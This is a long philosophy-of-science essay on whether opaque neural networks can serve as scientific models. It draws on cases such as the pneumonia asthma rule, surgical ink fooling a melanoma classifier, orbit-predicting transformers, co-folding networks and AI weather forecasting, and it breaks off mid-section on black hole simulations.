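
T² = a³

Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as the Earth is, so Kepler's third law gives it a year of √(5.2³), or about 11.9 Earth years, which is correct. Kepler published the law in 1619, and Newton explained it by gravity in 1687. In between, astronomers had good evidence that the planets followed the law, but they didn't know why.

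On this view, Schelling described a mechanism but had no evidence that it operated in real cities. Deep Patient was supported by evidence of a dependable connection between medical records and later illness, but it offered no mechanism.

A made-up case shows how much can depend on the missing part. Among 1,000 people, 200 have a high level of some protein in their blood. A disease develops in 80 of those 200 and in 80 of the other 800, so the risk is 40% for people with a high level and 10% for the rest. A network trained on enough such records will learn these risks. The protein may damage the body, or it may be harmless and a hidden infection may both raise its level and cause the disease.

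| | Protein causes the disease | Infection causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with a high level | 40% | 40% |
| Risk with a normal level | 10% | 10% |
| Cases among the 200 after a drug removes the protein | about 20 | about 80 |

The network makes the same predictions in both columns, so a trial of the drug would help to choose between them, but more records of the same kind would not. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that this is normal when people apply machine learning to large sets of indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms produce nearly the same relationships over the range the data cover, so neither accurate predictions nor a plausible story about them is enough to show that a network has found the mechanism.

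Sullivan could reply that she meant this all along, since she requires evidence that connects the "causes or dependencies" a model uncovers with those in the target. But tests on new patients can be enough to establish a dependency, while researchers will usually need an experiment to show that the link is causal. Jensen's term is useful because it separates the two. It fits the face classifier particularly well, because the network had found a real connection in the dating photographs and the dispute was over whether hormones or haircuts produced it.

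Unlike a trained network, though, Kepler's law fits on one line, so Newton knew exactly which regularity he had to explain. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (Termine, Ratti and Facchini, 2024), which also compares trained models with phenomenological ones, describes this difference. A scientist can draw the relation between age and cancer risk in a simple statistical model as a line on a graph, but she can't draw or write out the relation in a large network in a form people can understand, because it involves too many variables and isn't linear. Someone who wants to explain the regularity a network has captured may therefore first have to identify it, which brings back Boge's problem.

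Termine and colleagues add that people can build and train such a model with little theory of its subject, but need a good deal of background knowledge to apply and interpret it. This agrees with Sullivan's view that much of the evidence must come from outside the model.

### Whether a network represents its target

All of these authors assume that a network represents something in the world. Some philosophers hold that a model represents its target only if the two are sufficiently similar, and on that view it seems doubtful that networks represent their targets. The melanoma network, for example, takes in photographs reduced to 299 by 299 pixels and processes them as lists of numbers, which bear little resemblance to skin. According to Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Tamir and Shech suggest that changes like these can make it less plausible that a network represents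 anything.

Sullivan replies that similarity is the wrong test. She prefers the philosopher James Nguyen's account, in which a model represents its target if people can use a suitable key to draw true conclusions about the target from the model. A colour-inverted photograph of Barack Obama looks less like him than an ordinary one, but anyone who knows about the inversion can learn the same things from both. Similarly, Schelling's counters always end up segregated, but the key translates this into the weaker claim that real cities whose residents have mild preferences are susceptible to segregation.

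This answer works well for the shrunken photographs, since an engineer can say exactly how the program resized them, but less well for the inside of the network. Sullivan thinks people need two keys to interpret the network. One translates the weights into features that people can recognise, and the other connects those features with the target. She admits that nobody may know the right key for a given network, and that opacity might start to matter then. On Nguyen's account, a network without a known key may still represent its target, but people would have trouble interpreting it, as they would a map without its legend.

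For readers who insist on similarity, Sullivan also suggests treating networks as highly idealised models, like Schelling's, and asking when their idealisations fail. Her leading example is the simplest type of network, in which each node connects to every node in the next layer. She says its idealisation is that the inputs are causally independent of one another. That seems mistaken, because such a network contains no claim about how its inputs affect each other, so "abstraction" is a better word for what it does. It can also respond to combinations of inputs, like the small network described earlier whose output is 1 only if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. People can judge an idealisation only if they can say what it is, which is often hard with a trained network.

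A different way to approach the question is to ask which parts of a model stand for something. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a model "elementwise representational" if all its variables, relations and parameters represent something in the target. They illustrate this with a researcher who studies school grades in Portugal, which run from 0 to 20. She first predicts a student's maths grade from the student's grade in Portuguese:

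predicted maths grade = 10.46 + 0.77 × (Portuguese grade − 12.55)

Here 12.55 is the average grade in Portuguese, and 10.46 is the predicted maths grade of a student with that average. The predicted maths grade rises by 0.77 for each extra point in Portuguese, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.91. A student with 15 in Portuguese should therefore get about 12.3 in maths. If her assumptions are right, the researcher can read a claim about students directly off each number.

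Next she trains a neural network on all the information she has, including the students' ages and their parents' education. The average squared error on new students falls from 16.0 to 8.9, so a typical error falls from about 4 grade points to about 3. Some of this improvement may come from the extra information rather than the network. But she can no longer learn anything about students from any single weight, because a large weight may raise the predicted grade, lower it or have no effect, depending on all the others.

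Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that researchers can find a meaning for each part of a trained network, as some hope to do. In one image classifier, the same node responded to the heads of cats, the bodies of cars and bees. Even when a node seems to match a concept, changing it often doesn't change the output as expected. Training methods such as dropout make single nodes even harder to interpret, because they discourage a network from relying on any one node. These are good reasons not to expect single nodes to have clear meanings, though groups of nodes may be easier to interpret.

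Freiesleben and colleagues recommend treating only the whole network as a representation. A researcher can use the entire network to calculate a quantity, such as the average maths grade it predicts for students who have 15 in Portuguese, and estimate how uncertain the result is. If the network predicts well and she has chosen the quantity carefully, the result describes students as well as the network. It describes only associations, so any conclusion about causes needs further assumptions. Gaël Varoquaux, a machine learning researcher, similarly argues that scientists should reason more from their models' outputs, and defends black-box phenomenological models as good for science.

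Treating a network as a whole is enough for some scientific purposes, but not all. Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) gives an example from cancer genomics, the study of the genes involved in cancer. A biologist who wants to explain a cancer has to say which molecules are involved and how they act on each other. To get this from a network, she would have to match its parts with molecules and the relations between its parts with biological processes. Ratti considers this impossible because the networks that predict best are large, and the more parts a model has, the harder it is to grasp how they are organised.

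But biologists also want to sort tumours into types, which they can do without matching anything inside the network. They can compare its groups with clinical and laboratory measurements of the same tumours to see whether the groups pick out stable conditions. Ratti concludes that opacity prevents scientists from checking a network against their own standards only for some goals, mainly explanation. He also sees a risk that biologists who come to depend on such networks may put more effort into classification and prediction, which the networks do well, and less into the mechanisms they originally wanted to explain.

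## Features that have to be visible, shown by cases

People who use a network as a whole, without looking at its weights, still need to know some things about it. The best evidence for what they need to know comes from networks that did well in tests but would have misled their users. In weather forecasting, by contrast, opaque networks have worked well so far.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each input one weight. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk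 to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing scores 0.5.

One rule in a less accurate but readable rule-based model was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor but thought the pattern was probably real. Pneumonia patients with asthma did better because they received special treatment, usually by going straight to intensive care.

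Suppose 5% of these patients die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A model that predicts a 5% risk of death for them will pass any test on the hospitals' records, because the patients in those records had intensive care too. If doctors then rely on the model and send these patients home, four times as many of them will die.

Nobody showed that the neural network had learned the asthma rule, though people often retell the story as if someone had. The researchers inferred it because simpler models had learned the rule from the same kind of data. They knew how to fix it, for example by retraining the network without asthma patients, but they decided against using the network on real patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have seemed to be at low risk because they received such good care. The researchers chose logistic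 regression instead, where they could correct the asthma rule by changing one weight.

Caruana and colleagues later went back to one of the data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They trained a model that people can read piece by piece:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Here p is the patient's risk of dying and β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one input, such as age, raises or lowers the score on the left. The last sum covers ten pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. A risk of 10% corresponds to a score of −2.2. An input that adds 1 raises the score to −1.2, a risk of about 23%. A doctor who sees that the asthma term lowers the score can set that term to zero.

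This model had an AUC of 0.858 on the 4,352 test patients, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression. The networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, so the readable model lost little accuracy, if any. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also rated patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain as lower risk, patterns the earlier researchers had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

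Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the unrepaired model correct for insurers, who presumably want to know what will happen to patients under the usual care.

### Surgical ink

The link between asthma and survival was a fact about patients, but a network can also rely on something that has nothing to do with the patient's body. Surgeons often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested whether the ink affected a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The network classified 130 moles, of which 107 were harmless and 23 were melanomas, each without ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out of the picture.

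| Photographs | Melanomas detected | Harmless moles classified correctly (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 of 23 (95.7%) | 90 of 107 (84.1%) |
| With ink | 23 of 23 (100%) | 49 of 107 (45.8%) |
| Ink cropped out | 23 of 23 (100%) | 104 of 107 (97.2%) |

Marking the same moles with ink raised the network's false alarms from 17 to 58. A test on melanomas alone would have missed the problem, because the network detected slightly more of them when they were marked.

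The likely reason is that doctors tend to mark the moles that worry them, so ink and melanoma often appeared together in the training photographs. If 20% of those photographs show melanomas, and ink appears in 60% of the melanoma pictures but only 10% of the others, a picture with ink has a 60% chance of showing a melanoma. Training rewards a network for using this clue just as it does for using an irregular border. In a clinic that marks every mole, ink doesn't help identify melanoma, but the network will still raise its melanoma scores because of it.

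*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Robert Geirhos and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a shortcut. The rule works on the usual test data, because ink appears with melanoma there as it does in the training photographs, but it fails when conditions change.

Whether ink matters also depends on what the network has to distinguish. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes a network that distinguishes melanomas confined to the skin's outer layer from those that have grown deeper. Its developers kept photographs with ink because they thought the ink was probably less of a problem when every mole in their data needed surgery, but they admitted that surgeons might mark thick melanomas differently.

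### Orbits without Newton's law

A network can also make excellent predictions without having learned the law behind them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. The network had 109 million weights and was trained to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction.

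They then tested whether the network had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Here F is the force between a planet and its sun, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network by giving it some true forces and training it a little further to predict the rest. A network that already worked with masses and distances should learn this quickly. A planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's mass, so they included two true forces from each solar system used in the test, and the network then had to account only for the distance.

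The predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits distance, even though halving the distance quadruples the real force. The same method found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a simple model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

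Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello suggest how a network can predict so well without representing the full underlying state. Networks trained on records of games produced legal moves more than 99% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned some of these networks to reconstruct the board, the reconstructions were often wrong in ways that left the same moves legal. These networks had tracked enough of the position to continue the game, but not all of it.

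In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning damaged what it was supposed to measure. They left a network of the same kind unchanged and looked for a weighted sum of its internal values that matched the force. In unfamiliar solar systems, this sum had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 after fine-tuning. A weighted sum of the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's own computation accounted for part of the match. Every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and Internò and colleagues found that fine-tuning had weakened the network's record of speed and distance.

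Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovae badly. When they read the energy of the gas from the networks' internal values, the average error was about 140%. After fine-tuning, the error was 18%, apparently because the networks had learned about energy during the test.

This is a serious objection to the method, but it doesn't show that the orbit network used Newton's law. Finding the force among a network's internal values doesn't prove the network uses it to predict orbits, as Vafa and colleagues say of such tests in general. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted also contained a term besides 1/r².

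Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, changed the network instead. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and varied how many past positions the networks could use. For a short time step Δt, physics gives the next position approximately as

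r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. A network that has only the last two positions must work out something equivalent to a. One that has a hundred positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, much as Kepler might have done.

Liu and colleagues could read the force almost perfectly (R² about 0.999) from the internal values of a network given two positions. From a network given a hundred, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well (R² about 0.9). The second network also predicted orbits more accurately, because small errors in single positions affect a fitted ellipse less. Someone who chose between the networks by accuracy alone would therefore have picked the one from which the force was harder to read.

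Liu and colleagues set an easier problem, though. All their planets orbited stars of the same mass, while the stars in the earlier study ranged from 0.5 to 5 times the mass of our sun. Two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls on it, so remembering two positions would not have been enough in the earlier study.

This matters to someone who wants to use the network to explain orbits or to answer a new question, such as how strong the force is, but not much to someone who only wants to predict ordinary orbits.

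### Proteins with blocked binding sites

Drug designers need to know how a small molecule, called a ligand, fits into a protein. Co-folding networks predict the shape of the two together from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill tested whether these predictions respond to changes that should matter physically, in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions* (2025). According to Lill (2025), they used AlphaFold3, RosettaFold All-Atom, Boltz-1 and Chai-1.

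In one example, Masters and colleagues altered CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. The shape and charge of the surrounding amino acids hold ATP in its pocket. In one test, the researchers replaced these amino acids with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of the contacts with ATP. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky enough to fill the pocket. The networks still tended to put ATP in its usual place, sometimes with atoms overlapping. According to University of Basel's *AI models for drug design fail in physics*, more than half of the predictions in the wider study came out as if the protein were unaltered. Lill proposes building the laws of physics and chemistry into future networks.

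This is a harsh test, since the networks always produce some structure and had probably never been trained on a protein with such a pocket. But a designer may well want to know whether a mutation will stop a drug from binding, which is a milder version of the same question. The networks are probably using resemblance to known proteins as a shortcut. Škrinjar and colleagues, in *Have protein-ligand co-folding methods moved beyond memorisation?* (2025), found that the networks' success depended heavily on how similar a case was to the training data.

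A later test used unaltered proteins. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes* compares three neural networks, AlphaFold3, Chai-1 and the newer Boltz-2, with DOCK3.7, a conventional program that tries a ligand in many positions and scores each one. It covers 557 new structures of Mac1, part of a coronavirus protein, with different ligands. A reviewer judged the networks better at placing known ligands and the conventional program better at picking out promising molecules.

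The networks sometimes placed a ligand correctly even when they got the protein's shape wrong. That is convenient for a chemist who needs only the ligand's position. But the position physically depends on the shape of the pocket, so these results also suggest that the networks find it without relying on that physical relationship.

### Weather forecasts

In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running a neural network, AIFS, in regular service alongside its physics-based model. AIFS learned from decades of past weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats this with its own predictions as input. ECMWF reported that it outperformed physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price et al., 2024) had earlier reported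 that GenCast, a network from Google DeepMind, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 measures.

Nobody can say in full which patterns these weather networks use, and this seems to have done little harm so far. Their inputs and outputs are familiar quantities such as temperature, pressure and wind. Forecasting the weather doesn't change it, so the networks avoid the problem that treatment caused in the pneumonia data. Forecasters find out within days whether a prediction was right, and can compare it with physics-based forecasts.

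The known failures mostly involve weather that is rare or missing in the training data. Sun and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), retrained FourCastNet on data with no cyclones of categories 3 to 5. The network then failed to forecast category 5 storms, predicting weaker ones instead. But when they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network could still forecast them there, apparently because it had learned from storms elsewhere. Its range of validity was therefore wider than a list of the places and storms in the training data would suggest, but it did not extend to storms stronger than any in that data.

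*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang et al., 2025) reports a similar weakness in neural networks. ECMWF's physics-based model forecast record-breaking heat, cold and wind better than several leading networks, although the networks often did better overall. The networks tended to predict temperatures that were too low for record heat and too high for record cold. Because records are rare, an average over all days can hide these errors, even though record-breaking days are often when people most need a good forecast.

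### What has to be visible

These cases suggest that users need to know:

1. what the inputs and outputs measure;
2. how the data arose;
3. which features drive the output;
4. the model's range of validity;
5. which distortions are known.

Learning any of these does not require reading the model's weights. Good testing can make up for not knowing some of them, but not all.

Testing a model cannot replace knowing what its inputs and outputs measure, because a test only compares the outputs with what someone recorded. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because someone had entered zero when the rate was normal or not measured. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The model could do well on test patients whose records followed the same convention, but a hospital that entered a normal rate of 70 would be giving it a value that never appeared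 in the data. Doctors could also misread the output, which measured the risk of dying under the care that patients received, as the risk of dying at home.

A good enough experiment could in principle replace knowledge of how the data arose. Researchers could send pneumonia patients home at random and count the deaths, but Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to change or randomise care to get better data. The ink experiment was harmless and cheap by comparison. Even so, Winkler and colleagues had to suspect ink before they could test for it, and people who know how clinics take photographs are more likely to suspect it. In practice, researchers often rely on knowledge of where the data came from to decide which tests to run.

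The features that drive the output can more often stay hidden. Forecasters use AIFS without a list of its features because they can compare its predictions with the actual weather every day, under nearly all the conditions that matter to them. Winkler and colleagues did not need to know how the network recognised a mole to show that cropping the pictures restored its accuracy. But this works only if the tests vary the right things. The pneumonia data had 46 inputs, which make 1,035 pairs, and the researchers of the 1990s could not have run a separate experiment on each pair. In the readable model, they found suspicious patterns that they had not thought to look for. If an error would do serious harm and nobody can check the output soon afterwards, users should know the main features, at least in broad terms. Anyone who wants to explain the target needs to know them in any case, as the orbit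 networks show.

A model's range of validity has to be visible to its users. Testing is the main way to discover that range, and better tests can widen the known range or mark its edges more exactly, but they don't help a user who hasn't heard the results. A chemist has to know whether her protein resembles those on which a co-folding network did well, and a forecaster has to know that a coming heatwave may break records. A network could automatically warn users when a case is unfamiliar, so that they wouldn't have to remember the range, but someone would still have to test whether the warnings were reliable.

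Users do not need to know what causes a distortion if they know its size and direction. Many neural networks that forecast the weather, for example, learn by minimising the average squared error, which tends to blur their forecasts. Suppose a storm has an even chance of bringing a town 20 millimetres of rain or missing it. Forecasting 10 millimetres gives a squared error of 100 either way, while forecasting 0 or 20 gives an average of 200. Training therefore favours 10 millimetres, an amount that will not fall in either case. A farmer who wants the average rainfall over a season can use such forecasts as they are, but an engineer deciding whether to open a dam's floodgates needs to know that the network may forecast moderate rain when a downpour is possible.

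## Trusting a method without seeing inside it

Nobody can fully explain how neural networks predict the weather, but forecasters rely on them because they can compare each forecast with the weather that follows. Scientists have long relied on instruments in much the same way. Some philosophers therefore think people can establish an opaque model's reliability from outside, by testing it and checking its results against other methods. Others think neural networks differ too much from instruments for this to be enough.

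### Lenses, litmus and microscopes

*Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) uses two examples to show that people can have good reason to trust an instrument whose workings are opaque to them. Seventeenth-century astronomers didn't know how the lenses in their telescopes magnified, and the optics of the time couldn't explain refraction, the bending of light as it enters glass, but Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before anyone had the concept of pH.

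In his 1983 book *Representing and Intervening*, the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists believe what they see through a microscope, since most of them know little about its optics. One answer is that they can look at things whose structure they already know. A technician draws a grid with labelled squares, shrinks it photographically until it is too small to see, and makes a copy in metal. Under a microscope, the same grid and labels are visible. Another answer is that light and electron microscopes work on different physical principles but show the same tiny bodies in blood platelets. It would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false picture.

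### Computational reliabilism

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism is a general theory of this kind of trust. It holds that a person is justified in believing something if the belief comes from a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, one good cup of espresso could be luck, but if a reliable machine made it, the next cup will probably be good too.

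Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this to computer simulations and call the result computational reliabilism:

if S believes p because of m, and m is a reliable simulation, then S is justified in believing p

Here S is a person and p is a claim about the simulation's results, such as that the Arctic will get warmer. S doesn't have to follow the steps of the computation. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends the account to other algorithms, especially machine learning.

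The hard part is showing that m is reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence:

1. verification and validation;
2. robustness analysis;
3. a history of successful and unsuccessful uses;
4. expert knowledge.

Researchers verify that a program solves its equations. They also validate it by comparing its results with measurements and asking whether it will be accurate enough under the conditions it is meant for. Durán and Formanek regard these checks as strong evidence because they rely on mathematics. They consider expert judgement weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. A network like the melanoma classifier has no equations about its target to verify, so its users must rely more on validation.

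Researchers use robustness analysis to check whether different models give the same result. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy. One represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole populations connected by travel. According to Durán and Formanek, the results and key variables converged. This makes it less likely that the results came from a peculiarity of one model. But both simulations started from the same initial conditions, so their agreement is no evidence that those conditions were right.

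Goldman doesn't require people to know that the process they rely on is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter and expect researchers to have reasons for trusting a particular check. If a faulty random number generator sets the starting positions on Schelling's checkerboard, for example, researchers can't trust the segregation that appears. The generator therefore needs checks of its own, and those may need further checks. Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

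Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that demanding transparency instead leads to a similar regress. Suppose a doctor uses one program to classify skin cancers and a second to explain the first one's classifications. She now needs to know whether the explanations are right, and the second program may be opaque too. Durán and Jongsma conclude that such tools only move the problem, and that doctors should look for evidence of reliability. But reliabilism has its own regress, which weakens their argument. Its advantage is practical, because it is usually easier to compare a network's diagnoses with biopsies than to check an account of what happens inside it.

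People also have to decide which cases a network must be reliable for. The classifier that Winkler and colleagues tested recognised 84% of harmless moles when they were unmarked, but only 46% when they were marked with surgical ink. In a clinic that marks half of its harmless moles, it would recognise about 65%. So nobody can say whether the network is reliable without specifying which photographs it will receive. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Researchers have to group the cases sensibly before they test anything, which requires some knowledge of the subject.

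Even for one well-defined group of cases, tests have limits. If a network makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen cases, researchers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. To show that it goes wrong less than once in 1,000 cases, they would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake.

### Neither instrument nor expert

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but he denies that any familiar kind of justification explains why. He considers justification based on track records and the kinds we have for trusting instruments and experts.

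The general track record of neural networks is little help, because nobody counts the failed attempts to train one. A particular network's test score is more useful, but Duede gives two reasons why it isn't enough. First, training can produce many networks that score equally well but behave differently in use. Second, extreme events are far more common in some fields than a bell curve would suggest. About one value in 65 billion on a bell curve lies more than ten times as far from the centre as a typical value, compared with about one in 16 in the Cauchy distribution, one of Duede's examples. A test set from such a field can include many extreme events and still miss the next kind to occur.

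Some instruments work through a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, an electric field makes that electron free others, and the counter registers the resulting charge. This happens whenever the conditions are right, whether or not the user knows why, so people can trust such an instrument once they have found the limits within which it works. Duede argues that no such process connects a network's output to the world, because the network only calculates its output from whatever numbers it receives.

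He treats simulations as another kind of instrument, one that works by carrying out a procedure. Scientists know the principles behind the procedure and when those principles apply. They can list every calculation in a trained network too, but they don't know what principles, if any, those calculations follow.

Trusting a neural network also differs from trusting an expert. A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because other mathematicians can check the proof. Even if a network had something like reasons for its output, nobody could check them in this way.

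Duede partly overstates the contrast between neural networks and physical instruments. A trained network gives the same output each time for the same photograph, and a camera physically connects the photograph to the patient's skin. The important difference is how much we can infer from one successful test about the next case. Someone who has seen a lens magnify a church tower can expect it to magnify a ship, because the lens bends light in the same way whatever the light comes from. But a few strokes of ink can change a network's classification of a mole. Tests of a network therefore have to cover many more kinds of case, and the testers may not know which kinds matter.

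Duede concludes that trust in networks needs a new kind of justification. He suggests that this justification may come from experimenting on the networks themselves, much as scientists experiment on natural phenomena, though he thinks the methods for doing so are not yet dependable.

### Discovery and justification

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede argues, more optimistically, that a network's opacity is harmless if the network only suggests what to investigate. Opacity becomes a problem when scientists treat the network's output as a finding in its own right. His argument uses an old distinction between how scientists arrive at an idea and how they justify it.

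His clearest example comes from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometric and the algebraic properties of knots, but had no definite conjecture. They trained a network to predict one algebraic property, called the signature, from a list of geometric ones. It was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. They then measured which inputs mattered most, found three, and combined them into a new quantity that they called the slope. Their first conjecture about the slope failed for some specially constructed knots, so they revised it and proved this theorem:

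|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

Here σ(K) is the signature of a knot K, c is a constant, and vol and inj measure the volume and the narrowness of the space around the knot. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. Its proof doesn't use the network, so a mathematician who distrusts neural networks can still check every step.

Duede's other example is a network that forecasts where an earthquake's aftershocks will occur. It had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.583 for the existing theory. Geophysicists compared its forecasts with known physical quantities and found three, including the maximum change in shear stress, that accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts. Duede says that a theory built on these quantities has to be justified by its own evidence, so it doesn't matter whether the network represents them.

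That seems right, but the case also shows a drawback of using opaque models for discovery. Although the network drew attention to a real pattern, its size made it hard to see how simple the pattern was. In 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo reported that a statistical model with two adjustable numbers predicted aftershocks as well as the network, which had more than 13,000.

In *Imagine This*, Carter (2024) replies that scientists can use opaque networks for justification too, if they constrain the networks suitably. Carter compares this to imagination. Someone who pictures a couch and a doorway with the right dimensions may have good reason to think the couch will fit through, whereas a daydream of it fitting is no evidence that it will.

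Carter's main example is physics-informed networks, whose builders add physical laws to the training. For Norton's body falling through a thin medium, a builder could train a network to minimise

Σ(v̂(tᵢ) − vᵢ)² + λ Σ(dv̂/dt − g + kv̂)²

The left term measures how far the predicted speeds v̂ are from the measured speeds v. The right term measures how badly the predictions break the equation of motion, and λ sets its weight. This is a soft constraint, since the network can still break the equation but incurs a penalty for doing so. A hard constraint is one the model has to satisfy.

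Such a constraint gives scientists a reason to trust the network that doesn't come from test scores, so it answers part of Duede's worry. But that trust depends on the law being right. If the body falls so fast that friction grows with the square of its speed, the penalty will push the predictions towards the wrong answer. Carter also claims that constraints make networks more transparent, which is less convincing, because knowing one rule that a network follows doesn't tell you what else it has learned.

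### Four conditions for trust

Doboszewski and Elder think that scientists can sometimes accept the output of an opaque method as a finding. Their cases come from astronomy, and they propose four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers track the biases that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers test the method in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
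4. The results agree with those of independent methods.

The conditions on training data and bias always apply. Testing in an explored domain is enough for further work in that domain. Researchers who want to go beyond it also need agreement with independent methods.

A search for asteroids in pictures from the Hubble Space Telescope meets these conditions well. An asteroid that crosses the field of view during an exposure leaves a trail. Over a year, 11,482 volunteers looked through the pictures and found 1,488 trails. Kruk and colleagues used these classifications to train a network, then ran it on the whole archive up to March 2021. The search produced 2,487 new trails, and the scientists confirmed 1,701 of them by further analysis. They matched 670 of the confirmed trails with known objects.

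Nobody needed to know how the network recognised a trail, because people already knew what trails look like and could check each candidate. The checking was essential, since almost a third of the candidates were not confirmed. The scientists could trust the final list because of the whole procedure, including their own checks. Checking the candidates doesn't show how many trails the network missed. To estimate that, someone would have to search a sample of the pictures independently.

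### A sharper picture of a black hole

Pictures of black holes are harder to check. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio telescopes around the world to capture about as much detail as a single telescope the width of the Earth. But it collects only a small part of the signal such a telescope would, so many different pictures fit the same data. Programs that produce a picture have to add assumptions, for example that it is fairly smooth. The Event Horizon team runs several such programs and trusts only the features that their pictures share. In 2019 it published a picture showing a bright ring around M87*, the black hole at the centre of the galaxy M87.

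In 2023 Medeiros and colleagues used a machine learning method called PRIMO to make a picture about twice as sharp from the same data. From 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes, PRIMO had learned which fine details tend to go with which coarse ones, and it used these patterns to fill in what the telescopes had missed.

PRIMO was trained only on simulations of one general type, but it did well when its developers tested whether this mattered. For example, after training on black holes with one spin rate, it could reconstruct simulated pictures of black holes with other spin rates. It also gave accurate pictures after training on random blotchy patterns instead of black holes, though it needed more components.

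Bias is harder to rule out because the simulations assumed that M87* has a mass of about 6.5 billion suns, an estimate that came partly from the 2019 picture. PRIMO therefore used results from the 2017 observations to interpret those same observations, so agreement between its picture and the earlier one is not independent evidence.

The telescopes had observed M87*, but not at the finer resolution that PRIMO provides. Medeiros and colleagues also published a version of their image blurred to the telescopes' resolution. Doboszewski and Elder accept this version as more cautious, and say that scientists shouldn't treat the sharper image's extra detail as reliable. A larger set of telescopes could still test that detail as a prediction.

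PRIMO isn't a neural network, and people don't usually consider its learning method opaque. α-DPI does use a neural network, to estimate quantities such as the diameter of the ring. It is more opaque than PRIMO but easier to check, because existing programs do the same job. How far scientists can trust a method without seeing inside it therefore depends less on how opaque it is than on whether they have something to compare it with.

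### Simulations that fail for unknown reasons

The most troublesome opacity that Doboszewski and Elder found concerns Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the centre of our galaxy, and involves no machine learning. Astronomers model the black hole with simulations that use equations people wrote down to calculate how hot, magnetised gas moves in strong gravity.

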